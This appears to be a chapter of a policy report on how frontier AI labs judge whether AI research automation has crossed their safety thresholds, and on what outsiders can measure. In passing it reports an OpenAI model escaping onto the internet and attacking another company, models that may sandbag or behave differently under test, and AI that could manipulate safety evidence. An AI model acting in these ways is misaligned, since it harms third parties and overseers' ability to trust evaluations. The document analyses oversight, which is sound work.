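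A bank with a high LIBOR figure looked weak to almost everyone, whereas an AI company that reports extensive automation may attract customers and investors. The company does better by exaggerating its progress if reporting more automation gains it more from customers and investors than it loses through rivals and regulators, and by understating its progress or saying nothing if the loss is larger. The balance might change from month to month, for example when the company is about to raise money or a legislature is debating new limits. Different parts of one company might also want different figures, as managers and traders at Barclays did.

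A formal trigger could change a company's incentives abruptly. If limits began when AI did 50% of a company's research, the company might be happy to tell investors the share was 49% but very reluctant to report 51%. Barclays's submitters faced similar pressure. A manager told one that the bank's rate could be at the top of the range, as long as it was not a tenth of a percentage point above everyone else's.

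A company can exaggerate a claim only if outsiders cannot check it. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone with a scale can verify, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer specialist in the world, which nobody can verify without knowing what "best" means. A company's statement that AI does most of its research is closer to the doctor's claim, since it depends on how the company defines research. The number of hours a particular computer cluster ran would be closer to the diamond's weight.

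Having two audiences may make a company's public statements more credible. Verrecchia describes models in which a firm addresses investors and competitors at once. A boast that pleases investors may also provoke competitors, so the firm has some reason not to overstate its position. These models still do not produce full disclosure in a single round, and the restraint disappears if a company can tell each audience something different. Barclays, for example, told the press in May 2008 that it always quoted accurate LIBOR rates, weeks after a manager had hinted otherwise to regulators. Officials might catch a similar contradiction by comparing what an AI company tells investors with what it tells the government.

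Such comparisons matter because readers of an AI company's automation figure might not know whether to adjust it up or down. The direction of the error was easier to guess for LIBOR in 2008, when readers who knew banks feared looking weak could assume that the true cost of borrowing was probably higher than the published one.

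## How AI companies decide whether their own research automation has crossed a threshold

The leading AI companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, have each published a framework of capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability at which a company or law requires extra safeguards, reports or restraint. Each company sets the thresholds in its framework and decides whether it has reached them. Barclays, by contrast, chose its own LIBOR figures but was answering a question written by a trade body. During 2026 Anthropic repeatedly concluded that it had not reached its threshold for AI research automation, and on 10 November it told investors that it had.

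### The wording of the thresholds

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has two tests for whether the company's research automation has crossed the threshold, and meeting either is enough. The first is whether Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which the policy defines as within a factor of five.

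The second test concerns the pace of progress. Anthropic must see, or expect to see, AI capabilities improving twice as fast as they would without much help from AI, and twice as fast as the best sustained progress it has seen without such help, measured over at least three generations of models. Automated research, rather than extra staff or computing power, must be a plausible cause of much of the doubling. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

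Doubling the pace means fitting two years of progress into one. In Anthropic's example, computing power triples in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, a ninefold gain overall. A year at double pace therefore requires a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold. A 27-fold gain is three times the normal yearly gain but equals only one and a half years of progress.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, and OpenAI (2026) still described it in May as the foundation of its approach to severe risks. The framework sets two thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. "Critical" means fully automated AI research. The signs would be either an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists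 or several months in which each new generation of models takes about four weeks, a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also has two thresholds for research automation. A model reaches one if its use has already made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates. It reaches the other if it can do all the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, at roughly the same cost.

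These differences could lead two companies to draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence. METR estimates that capabilities at Anthropic are improving about twice as fast as before. That pace is close to Anthropic's threshold but far below OpenAI's fivefold threshold. Google DeepMind's conclusion would depend on whether its officials considered a doubling "substantial".

### Who decides, and what follows

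Anthropic's experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months, and the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. They send the report to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board. The report needs approval from the board and the trust only if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on comparing its risks with those that other developers are creating anyway.

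Crossing the threshold commits Anthropic to ambitious security research, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and better ways of finding holes in its safeguards. Anthropic also commits to keeping records of all critical development work, so that AI systems can search them for suspicious behaviour by employees or other AI systems. Some of this work began long before the declaration. Anthropic (2026) announced in April that the security projects had started, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) gives 6 October as the date it completed the work on finding holes.

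Anthropic recommends much stricter measures for the industry. For example, a developer should be able to argue convincingly that even its own chief executive could not use its models to cause a catastrophe. But it does not promise to meet these standards alone. Anthropic would delay development if it were clearly ahead of every competitor and could not yet show that its models were safe, or if all its close competitors had stronger safety measures. It can also pause for other reasons, and at the end of November it announced a delay to its next training run.

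Under the first version of its policy, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It dropped this commitment in February 2026, arguing that if one company paused alone, developers with weaker protections would set the pace of AI development.

At OpenAI, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do, and senior management makes the final decision. OpenAI will not release a model that has reached High until it has sufficiently reduced the model's risks. For a Critical model, it also requires safeguards during development, and it would halt further development until it had specified them. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique of these rules, objects that OpenAI has never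 defined safeguards that would meet the Critical standard.

Google DeepMind conducts a safety review before releasing a model that has reached a critical level. Google DeepMind (2025) extended these reviews to large-scale internal use for its research automation thresholds. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the latest revision, is positive about several of the changes but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

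| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing researchers | All its research scientists and engineers, within a factor of five of the cost | An agent better than human research scientists (Critical) | Any team at Google working to improve AI, at a similar cost |
| Faster progress | Twice the pace without AI's help, with further acceleration likely | Five times the 2024 pace for several months (Critical) | Substantially faster than historical rates |
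| Final decision | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Senior management, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group | Internal governance bodies |
| Main consequence | Security, monitoring and testing projects | Halt to development until adequate safeguards exist | Safety review before release or large-scale internal use |
| Information for outsiders | Public Risk Reports with redactions, and an outside reviewer for heavily redacted ones | Published safety findings when it releases a model | Published safety findings, and possibly notice to governments of serious risks |

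OpenAI's response to a Critical finding is the strictest of the three, but a strict response may make a company slower to declare that it has reached the threshold. Managers who would have to stop work have a reason to find the evidence inconclusive, as in the example of the hypothetical company willing to report 49% automation but not 51%. Anthropic's declaration required it to do little that it was not already planning. That may have made the declaration easier, but it also makes the warning less useful.

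### Thresholds that keep moving

Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024 and split it into two levels in March 2025. The lower level was the ability to automate the work of an entry-level researcher, and the higher was a dramatic acceleration in progress. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold, but acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. To avoid relying on that judgement alone, it published a separate report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work.

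Anthropic rewrote the whole policy two weeks later, and the current version has no threshold for entry-level work. Two further revisions clarified what counts as acceleration. In April, Anthropic specified that acceleration refers to the pace at which capabilities improve, not the productivity of its researchers. In July, it decided that steady or slowing progress would not cross the threshold, even if progress was much faster than it would have been without AI, because the trend might well continue without accelerating. It also acknowledged that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

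In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework, replacing the broad category "model autonomy" with the narrower category of AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind has revised its framework three times since the start of 2025. The latest revision, in April 2026, combined research automation with the risk of misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. It also added lower "tracked" capability levels in some areas, which could provide an earlier warning.

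Anthropic's revisions do not establish that it moves its threshold whenever a model gets close to it. Anthropic published the revisions and gave its reasons, and the July change did not prevent it from declaring the threshold met four months later. But the loss of the entry-level threshold removed an earlier grade of warning just when Anthropic was finding it hard to rule out that its models had reached that level. Revising a trigger can be good practice, as the experts who evaluated the Parkfield experiment advised, though the US Geological Survey had no commercial interest in the result.

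### How Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 shows how much these decisions depend on judgement. The assessment appeared in the model's system card, a document describing a model's abilities and risks. Anthropic tested the model on research tasks, surveyed its staff and collected examples of the model falling short of its researchers. The model did very well on the tasks, but a model that can do most of the tasks in a test may still be unable to do a researcher's whole job. Anthropic therefore could not tell from the high scores whether the model had crossed the threshold.

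Anthropic relied mainly on its staff's experience using the model in their daily work. Staff had tried to automate parts of that work, and the model did not seem close to replacing research scientists and engineers, especially senior ones. Two outside organisations, METR and Epoch AI, also tested the model before release and found weaknesses in how it judged ideas and tested hypotheses.

The pace of progress was harder to interpret because the model's capabilities had improved more than the earlier trend predicted. According to *Section 2*, a summary of the assessment, Anthropic was confident that advances by human researchers explained the gains. It had also investigated early claims that AI had made large contributions to its research and found that they did not hold up. The measurement reflected the help that earlier models had given, so it could not show how much Mythos Preview itself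 would speed up the next generation.

Anthropic estimated that the model made its staff about four times as productive, but did not take this to mean that progress was four times as fast. Research also needs computing power, and more people working on a problem may duplicate each other's efforts. A simple model shows how much this matters. If multiplying research labour by L multiplies the pace of progress by L^a, then

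pace = 4^a.

If a = 0.5, quadrupling productivity doubles the pace, which would meet Anthropic's figure. If a = 0.3, the pace rises by only about 52%, and doubling it would take roughly a tenfold increase in productivity. These values are illustrative, but two people who accept the same productivity figure could disagree about a, and therefore about whether the company had crossed its threshold.

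Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. It also acknowledged that the basis for this conclusion was hard to make clear to others. Outsiders cannot repeat several weeks of work inside Anthropic as easily as they can repeat a test.

Staff surveys have similar weaknesses. METR (2026) reviewed the survey in Anthropic's previous Risk Report, from February, and found that it provided little evidence about the overall risk. The survey had too few participants, its answer options were too coarse, and its questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one person's missing answer as a "no".

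One answer can matter in a small survey. Even if a company asks twenty researchers whether a model could replace a junior colleague and none says yes, the share of all its researchers who would say yes could still be as high as 17%, by the method used earlier for tsunami alarms. Asking more people would reduce this uncertainty, but would not help if most of them misjudged the model in the same way. People often misjudge how much AI helps them, and METR (2026) found that programmers' estimates of their own speed-up were quite unreliable.

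METR agreed with Anthropic's February report that the risk was very low, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It agreed because further tests and several weeks of public use had shown that the model could not automate research in key fields.

### From "not crossed" to "met"

Anthropic's published conclusions changed gradually and then abruptly. The table lists them for 2026.

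| Date | What Anthropic assessed | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 10 February | Claude Opus 4.6 | Entry-level threshold not crossed, but increasingly hard to rule out |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Not crossed, with less confidence than before |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Not crossed on either test |
| August | Models in use on 15 July | Faster progress, but by less than a factor of two |
| 1 September | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Well below human researchers, with acceleration in line with current trends |
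| 9 November | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Not met by this model, though uncertain |
| 10 November | Overall progress and expected future models | Met |

The July conclusion comes from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, and the September one from its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the two November conclusions and the wording of Anthropic's filings for its stock market listing.

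The judgment in the August report was close. In the public version, Anthropic put the acceleration below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a more cautious private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under two but it considered a higher figure plausible. METR saw the private version and calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from one of Anthropic's indicators. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

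The figures 1.97 and 2.03 fall on opposite sides of the threshold, but the measurements are too uncertain to distinguish them reliably. The public statement matched Anthropic's central estimate, which Anthropic considered more likely to be too high than too low. But it left out how close the estimate was to the threshold, the most important fact for a reader looking for a warning. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but considered it plausible that the July models had crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the models had not.

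The November conclusions concern different things, although they appear to contradict each other. In the system card of 9 November, Anthropic assessed one model. In the filing of 10 November, it assessed its overall pace of progress, including what it expected from future models. The policy allows this because the second test covers expected as well as observed acceleration. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, however, Mowshowitz (2026) accuses Anthropic of "gaslighting" readers in the system card's treatment of automated research.

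A company has good reason to declare that it has crossed a threshold based on what it expects, because waiting for firm evidence would make the declaration late. Benchmark scores show faster progress only after the research behind a new model has finished. Anthropic told investors in its 2 November filing that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards.

But expectations are hard for others to check. Anthropic did not specify which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR lists forecasts for future models among the evidence it could not discuss because of Anthropic's redactions. Nobody could check Anthropic's declaration by waiting for a set period to end, as anyone could with the Parkfield alerts, which proved false after 72 hours.

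The announcement was also easy to miss. Zinner found it in the amended filing but not in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. A company can face legal trouble for misleading investors in a filing, but filings are meant to inform people who might buy shares. Journalists did cover the announcement. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish news item, relays a Financial Times report on the declaration and criticism of Anthropic from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group.

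### Google DeepMind's statements of October and November

In October 2026, a few weeks before Anthropic's declaration, Google DeepMind reported that its own AI progress had not sped up significantly. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026), AI was writing most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. An internal index of capabilities had risen steadily, and one model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend. Google DeepMind attributed that score to more computing power and investment in the organisation.

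Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, seemed to disagree in an interview published on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026).

Part of the disagreement may come from different definitions of "recursive self-improvement". Kavukcuoglu used the term for AI that helps to build its successors, whereas the UK's AI Security Institute reserves it for a process that needs no human intervention. AI could help a great deal to build its successors while people still steered most changes to the code.

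The two statements may also refer to different things. Suppose a laboratory's capability index used to rise by 10 points a year. The easy discoveries then run out, and its researchers alone could now add only 4 points a year, but AI adds another 6. The index still rises by 10, so progress has not sped up. Yet AI accounts for 60% of the gains, and the laboratory is progressing 2.5 times as fast as it would without AI. An executive could call AI a major factor and an analyst could report no speed-up, both honestly. Under its July revision, Anthropic would not count this case as crossing its threshold.

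AI can also write most of the code without greatly speeding up research. If programming takes 40% of the time on a project and AI makes it ten times as fast, the project takes 60% + 4% = 64% of the original time, a speed-up of only 1.56 times. The other 60% is spent on work such as running experiments and deciding what to try next. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code* reports that AI's share of new code at Google had risen from 25% in October 2024 to 75%. That share can triple while the pace of research changes much less.

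More frequent releases don't necessarily mean faster progress, either. A company that releases models twice as often, each with half the usual improvement, is improving at the same rate as before. Kavukcuoglu was talking about faster releases, while the October finding was about an index of capabilities.

If Kavukcuoglu meant the same models whose gains the October report had attributed to computing power and investment, the two explanations differ considerably on AI's role. Google DeepMind could resolve this tension by publishing the index for a fixed period, along with its estimate of what progress would have been without AI. Until it does, there is no good reason to assume that either statement was dishonest.

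Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's answers may not contradict each other either. The two companies measured different models with different indexes, and one of them counted expected progress. AI may also really have been speeding up research more at Anthropic than at Google DeepMind that autumn. An official deciding whether the whole industry was accelerating could not simply average the two answers.

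### What a company can choose

Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance in 2024, because fixed tests could miss new risks and its most accurate tests changed frequently. It now makes an overall argument from whatever evidence seems relevant. This should produce better judgements, but outsiders can no longer compare a result with a pass mark that Anthropic set beforehand. They may not see the tests either. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* reports that the February report relied substantially on private tests, monitoring and survey data.

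Each Anthropic Risk Report covers models and activities up to a date that may be 30 days before publication. If Anthropic determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. Because the 30 days start at that determination, a busy or reluctant company could put off the deadline by starting its assessment later, as with the 24-hour rule for disease outbreaks.

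Researchers can often get much better results from the same model by giving it more time, better tools or several attempts. If a model solves a difficult task in 20% of attempts, then with ten independent attempts and the ability to recognise a correct answer, its chance of success rises to 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. In 2024 Anthropic reported that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques of this kind, although it considered the risk that it had seriously underestimated its models to be low. Volkswagen needed secret software to make its cars perform differently in a test, but an AI company could get a low score simply by leaving out these techniques, and an honest team short of time might do so by accident.

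Suppose a company's capabilities used to improve by 10 points a year on average and by 12 a year in its best period, and now improve by 21. That is 2.1 times the average rate but only 1.75 times the best rate. Anthropic's current policy requires a doubling against both baselines, so this company would not have crossed the threshold.

Companies interpret their own thresholds as well as write them. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer's duties include making "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". OpenAI faced questions about its interpretation in July 2026, after one of its models escaped onto the internet and attacked another company. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI was treating its newest model as High risk in cybersecurity, not Critical. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that if the incident didn't count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain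 how the threshold worked. The threshold could also be read as requiring a model to find a more severe kind of vulnerability, such as one that gives deep control of an operating system.

A company can make all of these choices in good faith and still miss the event. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes flexibility as the policy's fundamental design principle. Flexibility helps when the tests are immature, but it also means two careful people at the same company could apply the policy to the same evidence and reach different answers.

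### Should companies judge themselves?

Companies have good arguments for making these assessments themselves. Their staff use the models every day and can see where the models fail, and such observations were the most important evidence about Mythos Preview. Companies also employ most of the people who understand how the research works. An outside evaluator who visits for a few weeks might mistake a high test score for the ability to do a researcher's job, or overlook something the staff take for granted.

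Companies can also act quickly. In 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in cybersecurity, a conclusion it had reached only the night before. The announcement is also evidence that a company will sometimes make an unwelcome declaration about itself. OpenAI did not wait for proof that the model had those capabilities, which is sensible when a miss would do much more harm than a false alarm.

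Critics reply that access and expertise are reasons to involve a company's staff, but not to give the company the final decision. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that the system card for OpenAI's model GPT-5.5 includes outside evaluations for biology, cybersecurity and deliberate underperformance, but none for self-improvement. It argues that independent bodies should decide whether a company has crossed a threshold, because the company's commercial interests depend on continuing development. Outside reviewers can add something. METR caught the miscounted survey answer and noticed how close the August estimate was to two, though it largely agreed with Anthropic about the level of risk.

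Anthropic accepts much of this argument. It writes in its policy that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a case that their systems are safe, and whether that case is adequate. The policy already requires an outside review if Anthropic has crossed the research automation threshold and its report omits information that a reader would need to assess the risk. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve them.

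Outside judges are also desirable because Anthropic warns in its policy that, as automation advances, AI systems might do much of the research behind its risk assessments and might be capable of manipulating the evidence. Its August 2026 *Risk Report* already includes a review of the misalignment section by Claude, the company's own AI model. A rising river does not make a river gauge less reliable, but if a company relies on AI to assess AI, its evidence could become harder to trust as the models become more capable.

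The hardest objection to answer is that publishing the evidence might help competitors accelerate too, and so increase the risk that the alert is meant to reduce. A company can avoid this by showing the evidence to an evaluator in private, but it may then want control over what the evaluator publishes. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assessed another part of the August report, but it did neither. For its later assessment of research automation, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they mattered to the findings. Readers could therefore tell that important evidence was missing, but they still had to trust METR's account of what that evidence showed.

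## What outsiders can measure of AI research automation

Seismologists can record an earthquake without anyone's permission. The closest equivalent in AI is for outsiders to test a model after its developer releases it. Anyone who pays for access can run such a test and publish the result, but the test measures what the model can do, not how much research it does inside a company.

### Time horizons

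The best-known outside measure is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length means the working time a skilled person needs, not how long the model runs. METR times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to a model. Models succeed less often as tasks get longer, so METR fits a curve to the results and finds the length at which the success rate is 50%. A simplified version of the curve is

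p = 1 / (1 + t / h),

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs and h is the horizon. With a horizon of 27 hours, a model would complete 90% of three-hour tasks, half of 27-hour tasks and a quarter of 81-hour tasks. Someone who needed it to succeed 80% of the time would have to give it tasks of less than seven hours.

The time horizon is now doubling about every 3.6 months, according to METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues). It was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimisation, they usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

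At the new pace, the horizon grows tenfold in a year. From 2019 to 2025 it grew about 3.3-fold a year, based on the estimate in METR (2026) that it doubled about every seven months.

### Why long tasks are hard to measure

Most of METR's original tasks took people eight hours or less (METR, 2026). Once models can do nearly all the tasks in a test, the results no longer show how much better one model is than another, so METR needs longer tasks. Calibrating these takes a lot of human work. Three people each attempting forty 30-hour tasks would need 3,600 hours in total, or nearly two years of full-time work for one person. By the time they finish, the tasks may be too easy for newer models.

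Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that METR's time-horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026 was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than twelve times the bottom, a gap equal to about thirteen months of progress at the latest pace. The interval was wide because there were few very long tasks, and METR had often guessed how long they would take a person instead of measuring it.

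In January, Cotra predicted that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of 2026, but by March thought this "much too conservative". METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is close to the original prediction. The tasks had changed in between, so the match doesn't prove that prediction right, but it shows how much an estimate can depend on the choice of tasks.

The human times are uncertain too. METR averages the times of the people who succeed at a task and treats the result as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026), found that including failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. If METR's testers as a group were unusually fast or slow, by as much as individuals differ from one another, the horizons would be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The true value of a 27-hour horizon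 could then be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

The doubling time is more reliable, because multiplying every horizon by the same number leaves it unchanged. It changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. It could still be biased if METR used stronger testers for the harder tasks. Their fast times would make long tasks look shorter than they are, and recent progress look slower than it is.

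An alert based on how fast the horizon is growing would therefore be better justified than one triggered at a fixed horizon of, say, 40 hours. But nobody can estimate a growth rate until several new models have come out.

Even a steady doubling time may not mean steady progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models had already passed 30 minutes by March 2025, so horizon growth probably overstates earlier progress more than recent progress.

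### Research questions without an answer key

AI time horizons are measured mostly on tasks that a computer can grade. Much of research can't be graded this way, and AI has done worse on that work when outsiders have tested it.

AI agents are weak at originality even when a computer can score their results. The company Prime Intellect gave agents a research task in which they could improve a score step by step. Agents in its earlier experiments had struggled to find new ideas, possibly because they focused too much on changes other people had already proposed, so this time it cut off their internet access. The models differed greatly in which experiments they chose, how carefully they ran them and how they interpreted noisy results. But no run produced a fundamentally new method, and the techniques that worked best all resembled ones already in the research literature.

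If a research question has a published answer, a model may have learned it in training or may find it online. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, avoided this by using two papers that were not yet public, which researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave the central question of each paper to an AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, extra computing power for experiments and full access to the web. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

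The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers were clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed directions much like those the authors had taken. They then tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. Over dozens of rounds, AI reviewers never recommended acceptance and raised many of the problems that the human reviewers later found. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats.

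Two rejected papers are too few to give a good estimate of the true success rate, just as two false alarms were too few to judge Parkfield's alerts. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. But the agents' specific mistakes are more informative than the number of rejections, and nearly all of these mistakes recurred in a second run on one of the questions, which used GPT-5.6 Sol and different software.

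Anonymous peer review would remove the reviewers' bias, but it is a noisy test. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A company can also submit many papers and announce only the successes. If each paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a company that submits twenty has an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted.

Newer models have improved on open-ended work but still fall short. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. But METR rated the designs of recent models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below" a year earlier. The research group Epoch AI tried six models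 on its own staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### How rapid gains and weak research fit together

The way companies train models explains part of the gap. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. A computer can check in seconds whether a program runs correctly, so a model can learn from millions of attempts. But a team might need several months to find out whether a research direction was worth pursuing. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics, and warned that the speed-up might not extend to work that is harder to check.

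A research project also depends on several abilities. Suppose that an AI system chooses a worthwhile question 30% of the time, completes the engineering 95% of the time and recognises a dead end 30% of the time. If the project needs all three and they are independent, it succeeds about 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.95 × 0.3). Perfect engineering would barely raise that rate, but raising the two weak abilities to 80% would bring it to about 61%. Results from a test that records only whether the whole project succeeded might therefore change very little for a long time and then change quickly, making the test a poor precursor. Testers could get earlier notice by scoring each ability separately, as Kirgis and colleagues did when they studied where the agents went wrong.

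People can also supply the judgement that AI lacks. A model that would fail at a research project on its own may still speed it up considerably if a researcher chooses the question and abandons the dead ends. So AI's weak results on open-ended research are consistent with METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic are improving about twice as fast as before.

*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) describes a small trial in which participants spent eight hours making a training program run faster. Each was randomly assigned to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This compares two AI models, so the gain over working without AI could be larger. But the task was the kind of work AI does best, because a computer can check progress by timing the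 program.

Companies' accounts differ on how much judgement people still exercise. According to The Decoder, Anthropic has reported that people make only a single-digit percentage of decisions about the direction of its research. That seems hard to reconcile with agents that pursued dead ends for days. Both could be true if AI makes many small decisions and people make the few that matter most, since the percentage counts all decisions equally.

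Estimates of time horizons disagree in a similar way. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam compares forecasts based on METR's trend with data that OpenAI and Google have published about tasks their employees give to AI. He reports that, at an 80% success rate, the forecast horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or eighteen months of progress at METR's pace. Some of the gap may arise because Naam uses estimates converted from an index of many benchmarks, not METR's own tests of those models. But employees' tasks are also messier than METR's and closer to what an AI alert would be about, and outsiders cannot check them.

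### The cost of late access

Companies use new models internally before they release them. If the horizon doubles every d months and outsiders get a model m months after the company's researchers do, the company's best model will be ahead of the one outsiders are testing by a factor of

2^(m / d).

If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by a factor of 2^(6 / 3.6), or about 3.2, during a six-month lag. When outsiders measured a horizon of 27 hours, the company would already have a model with a horizon of about 86 hours. The table shows the results for other lags and for the older doubling time of seven months.

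| Lag | Internal horizon, doubling every 3.6 months | Internal horizon, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 1 month | 33 hours | 30 hours |
| 3 months | 48 hours | 36 hours |
| 6 months | 86 hours | 49 hours |
| 12 months | 272 hours | 89 hours |

The calculation assumes that unreleased models follow the same trend as released ones. A model six months from release may be only half finished, which would make the real gap smaller. The lag also includes the time it takes to run the tests and publish the results.

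The lag between internal and public models would be easy to correct for if it were constant, but each company chooses how long to keep a model to itself. Suppose a government wants an alert when internal models reach a time horizon of 80 hours and, assuming a six-month lag, sets the trigger at 25 hours for public models. If the lag is only one month, the alert will go off when the internal horizon is about 30 hours, which is a false alarm. If the lag is a year, the internal horizon will already be about 250 hours. Hawaii's forecasters can allow for a tsunami's travel time because it depends on the depth of the ocean, which nobody can change to avoid a warning.

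Some evidence suggests that public models alone give a misleading picture. Including unreleased models raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 times to 1.9. It also undermines an argument that Mowshowitz says could be made from the released Claude models alone, that one of them was a big step forward and the pace was otherwise normal. METR's staff had not expected to find much acceleration, and neither had the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

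Companies run their models with far more computing power than most customers can afford, so outsiders with access to the same model may underestimate what a company can do with it.

Evaluators can shorten the lag by testing a model before its release, but they then depend on the developer. OpenAI gave METR early access to GPT-5.6 Sol, including its unedited reasoning. METR (2026) worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what it published. An evaluator may also need information that only the developer has. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it looked for signs that the model was deliberately doing badly and judged this unlikely. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that OpenAI's answers to a checklist made it more confident that the results weren't misleading. Models may behave differently when they are being tested,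 and an evaluator who sees only their answers may not notice.

### Computing power as a physical trace

AI runs on chips, which need buildings and electricity. A large data centre is hard to hide because satellites can photograph its construction and it needs a connection to the power grid. Chip makers report their sales to investors, and Epoch AI collects public data on both data centres and chip sales. Of all the evidence about AI research, data on this hardware is the most similar to the physical signs that forecasters of natural hazards rely on.

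The same chips can answer customers' questions, train a new model or run thousands of AI agents on research, and a data centre looks much the same from outside in each case. A company could hand over most of its research to AI without putting up another building.

Companies can now train a leading model without filling a giant data centre for months. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. He adds that public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high.

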